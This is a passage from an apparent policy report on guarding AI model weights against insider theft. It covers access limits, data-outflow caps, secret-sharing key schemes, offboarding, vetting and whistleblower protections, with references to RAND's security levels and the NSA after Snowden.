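Simple proportionality therefore doesn't work for comparing different secrets, or for counting everyone who has ever worked near one. It remains a reasonable assumption among people with the same access to the same secret, and nothing in these records contradicts it. For a developer, one more engineer who can read the weights probably matters more than dozens of people who know only which building holds them.

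## Ways to keep the pool small and make old access useless

The most direct way to protect a held model is to let fewer people read or copy its weights. This doesn't address people who have already had access, so a developer also has to make sure that anything they remember or kept is useless, and stay in touch with them after they leave. These measures usually slow research or leave fewer people who could notice if the company itself misused the model.

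### Fewer people with access

A company cannot control who reads the weights unless it knows where every copy is. At SL2, RAND recommends keeping the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either blocking stray copies or searching for them regularly. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make another copy.

RAND's SL3 measures also limit how many people have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the company restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. At these limits, between 100 and 170 people would have some form of access, depending on how much the groups overlap. That is not far below the 200 in the running example. Some experts RAND interviewed were sure that the weights cannot be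 secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth its drawbacks.

The exact number matters less if most people can use the model without being able to copy it. A researcher can send the model text and read its answers, or train it further through functions the security team has checked, without becoming an access holder. If that researcher resigns, the pool gains at most someone with path knowledge. This restriction makes it harder to do research that looks inside the model. RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, requires full access to the weights.

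The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft of the rules, proposes keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", closed networks that each occupy a single building. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed could run there. A researcher who normally tries ten ideas in an afternoon would have to submit each one for testing.

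Developers may hold a model to give safety researchers time, so rules that slow those researchers can make the hold longer. Suppose the rules slow research by a fifth, so a four-year hold takes five years. If the developer cuts access from 200 people to 50 on the first day and 35% of the 50 are replaced each year, about 288 people will have had access by the end, including the 150 who lost it at the start. Without the cut, and with the same turnover rate, 480 people would have had access by the end of the four-year hold.

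Permissions that expire automatically end access that nobody remembers to remove, and RAND recommends that nobody have standing access at SL3. In the earlier example, with 30 job changes a year, up to 50 people had leftover permissions after five years. If every permission expired after 90 days, only people who had moved within the past 90 days could still have one, or about seven at most. But someone has to check each renewal, because a manager who renews 50 names with one click restores standing access.

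Checking is easier with a single list that records each person, what they can do and when their permission ends. The list should include contractors, some of whom a developer may otherwise know only as a vendor's shared account. Thiergart and colleagues would rate the staff of outside developers on the same scale of sensitivity as employees, and pass security requirements down through subcontractors. A foreign intelligence service would want this list, so very few people should be able to read it.

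Two-person approval limits what one dishonest person can do alone, but it doesn't shrink the pool and may enlarge it, because every approver has access. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, with no emergency option that lets one person skip the check. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that a thief who controls two employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight. The security specialist Schneier points out in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs.

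Separate work areas mainly limit path knowledge. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI's turnstiles and Meta's approval requirement for laboratory visitors serve the same purpose. Neither company has published evidence of how well this works. In a talk on protecting data centres (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

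### What came of the NSA's cut

In August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures, NSA director Keith Alexander said the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90%. Snowden had been one of about 1,000 such administrators, according to The Fiscal Times. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the agency would make the cuts over several years as it automated much of the work of moving data and securing networks.

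In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) doubted that anyone could automate 90% of an administrator's job or that doing so would improve security. He still agreed with the aim, and wrote elsewhere that limiting the number of trusted people is the best defence.

In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general examined the reforms that followed Snowden's leak. The audit, which became public in redacted form the next year, found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges or the number of people authorised to transfer data. The agency could not document how many people initially had this authority, because it had kept the list in a spreadsheet that later became corrupted. The public record therefore doesn't show how close the NSA came to its 90% target.

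The plan also focused on one kind of job. Harold Martin, who was not the kind of insider the announcement described, was still keeping stolen material at home when the FBI arrested him three years later. Before starting a similar cut, a developer would need an accurate list of everyone with access, whatever their job titles.

### Limits on what can leave

A developer can reduce the danger from people with access by limiting how much data can leave the machines that store the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it works even if nobody notices a theft in progress. A long hold makes the limit less effective because a patient thief can take the weights out slowly.

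The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up about 2 terabytes. But RAND warns that a thief could copy just four bits of each weight and still get a model that performs decently. That smaller copy would be 500 gigabytes. The table applies several of RAND's example limits to the smaller copy, assuming the thief can use the whole allowance.

| Limit on outgoing data | Output in a year | Time to remove 500 GB |
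|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | About 143 years |
| 1% of the full file a year | 20 GB | 25 years |
| 5% of the full file a year | 100 GB | 5 years |
| 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 10 months |

The last limit is stricter than it looks, because it applies at SL5, where several people must review anything that leaves the isolated network. RAND also advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of the file's size. On that basis, the 5% limit would allow only 10 gigabytes a year, and the theft would take 50 years.

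The amounts allowed under an annual limit add up over the years, and even part of a model may be dangerous. A developer that expects a hold to last five years should therefore set a limit for the whole period as well as for each year. For a shelved model, the limit for the whole period can be close to zero.

In a heated debate among RAND's experts, some thought output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. A team that studies a model's internal activity may produce huge amounts of data, and would have to analyse it inside the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites could also become impossible. Guards also have to keep disks and other storage devices out of the room.

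### Keys that former custodians cannot rebuild

For a shelved model, the developer can encrypt the weights and make sure nobody leaves with a working key. The arrangement described earlier, in which any three of five custodians can rebuild the key, uses secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

As a small example, let the key be the number 7. The company chooses a curve at random whose value at zero is 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any three points determine a curve of this kind and therefore its value at zero. Custodians 1, 2 and 3, whose shares are 12, 21 and 34, can calculate:

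3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two custodians cannot do this, because infinitely many such curves pass through two points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two custodians can learn nothing about the key from their shares.

If one of the five original custodians leaves each year for five years, and each successor inherits the leaver's share unchanged, ten people will have held the five shares, two for each. At the start, 10 groups of three could rebuild the key. If the leavers kept copies, 80 groups could do so after five years, and 10 of those would consist entirely of former custodians. The first such group would exist after three years.

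In 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues described a solution called proactive secret sharing, which changes the shares without changing the key. The custodians add a second random curve that equals 0 at x = 0, such as g(x) = 4x + x².

| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 21 | 12 | 33 |
| 3 | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| 4 | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| 5 | 72 | 45 | 117 |

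Three new shares still give the key, because 3 × 17 − 3 × 33 + 55 = 7. But two old shares and one new one give 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 55 = 28, which is not the key. In practice, each custodian contributes a random curve, so nobody has to see the key or know the whole second curve.

If the custodians refresh the shares every time one of them leaves, each former custodian has a share from a different version, so they can't combine their shares to rebuild the key, however many of them there are. This works only if the remaining custodians destroy their old shares. If custodian 1 left first, and custodians 2 and 3 secretly kept their shares from that version and left later, the three could still rebuild the key. Smart cards that overwrite old shares automatically are safer than a promise to delete them.

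Replacing the key protects the developer's current file, but a thief who copied the encrypted file two years ago can still open that copy with the old key. The developer therefore has to destroy every share of the old key as well as encrypt the weights again. Refreshing the shares also protects old stolen copies, because it stops former custodians from rebuilding the key that opens them.

Keeping the key hidden from everyone is safer still. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it, so a custodian can approve its use for years and leave without ever having had a chance to copy it. At SL5, RAND would also prohibit any backup method for recovering a lost key. This gives a thief one less way to get the key, but the developer could lose the model forever if three of the five custodians lost their shares.

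Encrypted storage suits a shelved model much better than one in daily use, because a model has to be decrypted to run. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, and it ranked fourth in importance among possible improvements in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 20 leaders and experts. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that manufacturers of current AI chips do not promise protection against physical attack, and that better hardware takes years to develop. A developer that uses its held model every day will therefore depend on trusted staff for some time.

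### Making old knowledge expire

The developer can make former insiders' knowledge obsolete by moving the weights, changing the procedures and replacing the people who approve requests. In the earlier formula for the useful pool, these changes raise d, the rate at which old knowledge goes stale.

With 50 access holders, a 35% replacement rate and d = 0.5, the useful pool settles at 85 people, of whom 35 are former insiders. If frequent changes raised d to 2, it would settle at about 59. But the people who carry out a move learn the new arrangements. If the changes gave path knowledge to about 52 additional people a year, they would add as many people to the pool as they removed. Small teams should therefore make the changes, preferably with the same people each time.

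Some changes are much easier to make than others. A developer can change alarm codes and the order of guard patrols in a day, but moving a model in daily use to another data centre may interrupt research for weeks. A shelved model on a few encrypted disks is easy to move, although each move gives a thief a chance to intercept it.

The developer could also leave a fake copy of the weights at the old location. Any attempt to open it would raise an alarm, and a thief relying on a former insider's directions might go there first. RAND includes such decoys among its SL3 measures, but adds that many experts consider them ineffective. A decoy would at least be cheap, and it would work best if few people knew about it.

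If nobody needs the model, the developer can delete every copy, which makes knowledge of how it was guarded useless. The developer would lose what it spent on training, and safety researchers would lose a model they wanted to study. In late 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of models it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This would rule out deleting a model like Model 2. A company that makes this commitment also takes on guarding some of its models indefinitely.

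### After someone leaves

The first task is to end all of a leaver's access. Alabama OIT's *Personnel Security Policy* (2025) requires the US state's agencies to disable accounts within three business days, and applies the same deadline to temporary reassignments and leave. Covering reassignments is sensible, because FEMA's automatic backups missed people who changed jobs. But three business days is too long for someone who can copy the weights. A developer can end that person's access before the conversation about leaving begins.

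Resilience and Recovery Tasmania's guidance *PESEC-3* (2025) also tells government agencies in the Australian state to remind departing staff of their continuing duties, share security concerns and manage any remaining risk. These steps cost little and hardly affect research, but the evidence for them is weak. Audits show that organisations often fail to close accounts, but they don't measure how many thefts are prevented by closing accounts promptly. A signed statement also proves little by itself. For example, Xuechen Li signed xAI's exit certificate a week after, according to the company, he had copied its files.

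A duty of confidentiality can last for life. Americans who receive access to classified information sign an agreement with no end date. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a similar duty against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval, and he had to give up his profits. An AI company can likewise require former staff to protect a trade secret for as long as it remains secret. This gives the company grounds to sue and may deter a former employee from talking to a rival. It probably does less to deter a spy, who already expects prison if caught, and former staff will still know the secret.

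Some companies pay departing staff to wait before starting a new job. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to paid non-compete agreements of up to a year. A year's delay protects research ideas that will soon be out of date, but the location of a shelved model may stay useful for longer. A foreign intelligence service can also approach someone during that year. And a researcher who has to sit out a year in a fast-moving field may resent it, which would make them easier to recruit.

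Non-compete agreements are void in California, and since January 2024 state law has explicitly covered those signed elsewhere. A company there can pay an employee to work through a notice period, but it generally can't stop that person from resigning immediately and joining a competitor. It could offer former access holders a monthly payment for staying in touch and reporting suspicious approaches. The payment should not depend on where they work, because that could make it a non-compete agreement in effect.

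Some evidence from another field suggests that supporting former insiders can help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments gave research grants to its former weapons scientists to keep them from selling their skills to countries seeking such weapons. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it. The survey measured only what people said they might do, and scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways. Former AI engineers are also far richer, so useful support for them might be a lawyer, help for a threatened relative or introductions to legitimate employers.

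A duty to report approaches could also continue after employment ends. Since 2022, American law has barred certain former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave, and has required them to report any such work for five years. An AI company can write a reporting duty into its contracts, but would struggle to find out who had broken it. A single telephone number that stays the same for years would make reporting easier and cost almost nothing.

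RAND cites a Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees took information. Colleagues have fewer chances to notice such behaviour in someone who has left. The company could ask former staff to agree to further checks on their finances and foreign ties, but few would welcome this without generous pay. Even the US government normally stops its continuous vetting when a person no longer needs a clearance, and relies on the law to protect what they remember.

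### Vetting without government clearances

Most AI staff have no security clearance. Only a government agency or a company with classified work can sponsor an applicant, who normally must be a US citizen. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the process is too slow for AI companies, and that many of their technical staff are not US citizens, including some they may be unable to replace.

The SL5 Task Force has designed a private substitute with five levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues give its main requirements, which become stricter at each level.

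| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks, account audits; new screening every 18 months at level 1 |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and their referees; notice of travel; two-person approval |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians, close monitoring of sensitive systems, restrictions after employment; new screening every 13 months |

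Everyone would fill in a long background form modelled on the government's. Only people at level 5 could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. At least one custodian would also have to approve any operation on the weights.

These rules could make current access holders safer without removing anyone from the pool. They would do less about people who have left, because the post-employment restrictions would apply only at level 5 and California would not enforce a ban on joining a rival. But they could enlarge the pool if the company needed more custodians to escort visitors. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week, far more than a shelved model in a locked room needs.

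RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights, compared with 13 months in the task force's draft. Neither gives evidence that its interval catches more spies, so how often to repeat the checks is a matter of judgment. Because a debt or a quarrel can arise between any two checks, regular contact with a manager who knows the person may be more useful than another screening form.

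Privacy law limits how a company can screen and monitor people. US federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and California gives employees rights over background checks and personal data. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they propose is feasible in those two states. They also have no settled way to screen foreign citizens to the same standard as Americans, whose records are easier for an American company to find.

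According to the draft, private vetting alone is probably not enough for SL5. It suggests classified contracts, shared government information or new legislation. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed that federal agencies design screening for people with access to sensitive AI systems, with exceptions to employment law where necessary. The proposal cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. Workers who enter the protected areas of American nuclear plants without an escort undergo background checks and psychological assessments, and their supervisors watch for changes in behaviour. The proposal also calls for clear procedures for employees who receive threats, and for faster security clearances for important industry staff so that the government can share secret warnings with them.

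Government help would give a company better information about foreign contacts than it could collect itself, but would also create another set of officials who know which people guard the weights. Gekker and colleagues include vetting among the areas where companies and governments should cooperate, but not among the ten most important.

### Whistleblowers and outside scrutiny

A small, closely watched team working in strict secrecy is harder for a spy to enter, but it also makes misconduct by the company's leaders easier to hide. If only 20 people can run a held model, the leaders can use it for something they have promised not to do as long as those 20 people stay silent.

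The law limits how much silence a company can demand. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees who assess or manage severe risks at large AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The California law is too narrow for a long hold because it does not cover many contractors and former employees.

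Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. After journalists reported this in 2024, OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise. Such a threat does little to protect the weights, and it gives people who have just left a reason to resent the company.

A confidentiality agreement for a hold could forbid signers from disclosing the weights or how the company guards them, while stating plainly that they may report danger or lawbreaking to named officials. Those officials would need a secure way to receive reports, because a report about a security flaw would reveal the flaw to anyone who intercepted it. Embedded evaluators would add to the pool of insiders, but a developer that kept them all out would be asking the public to trust the few people left inside.
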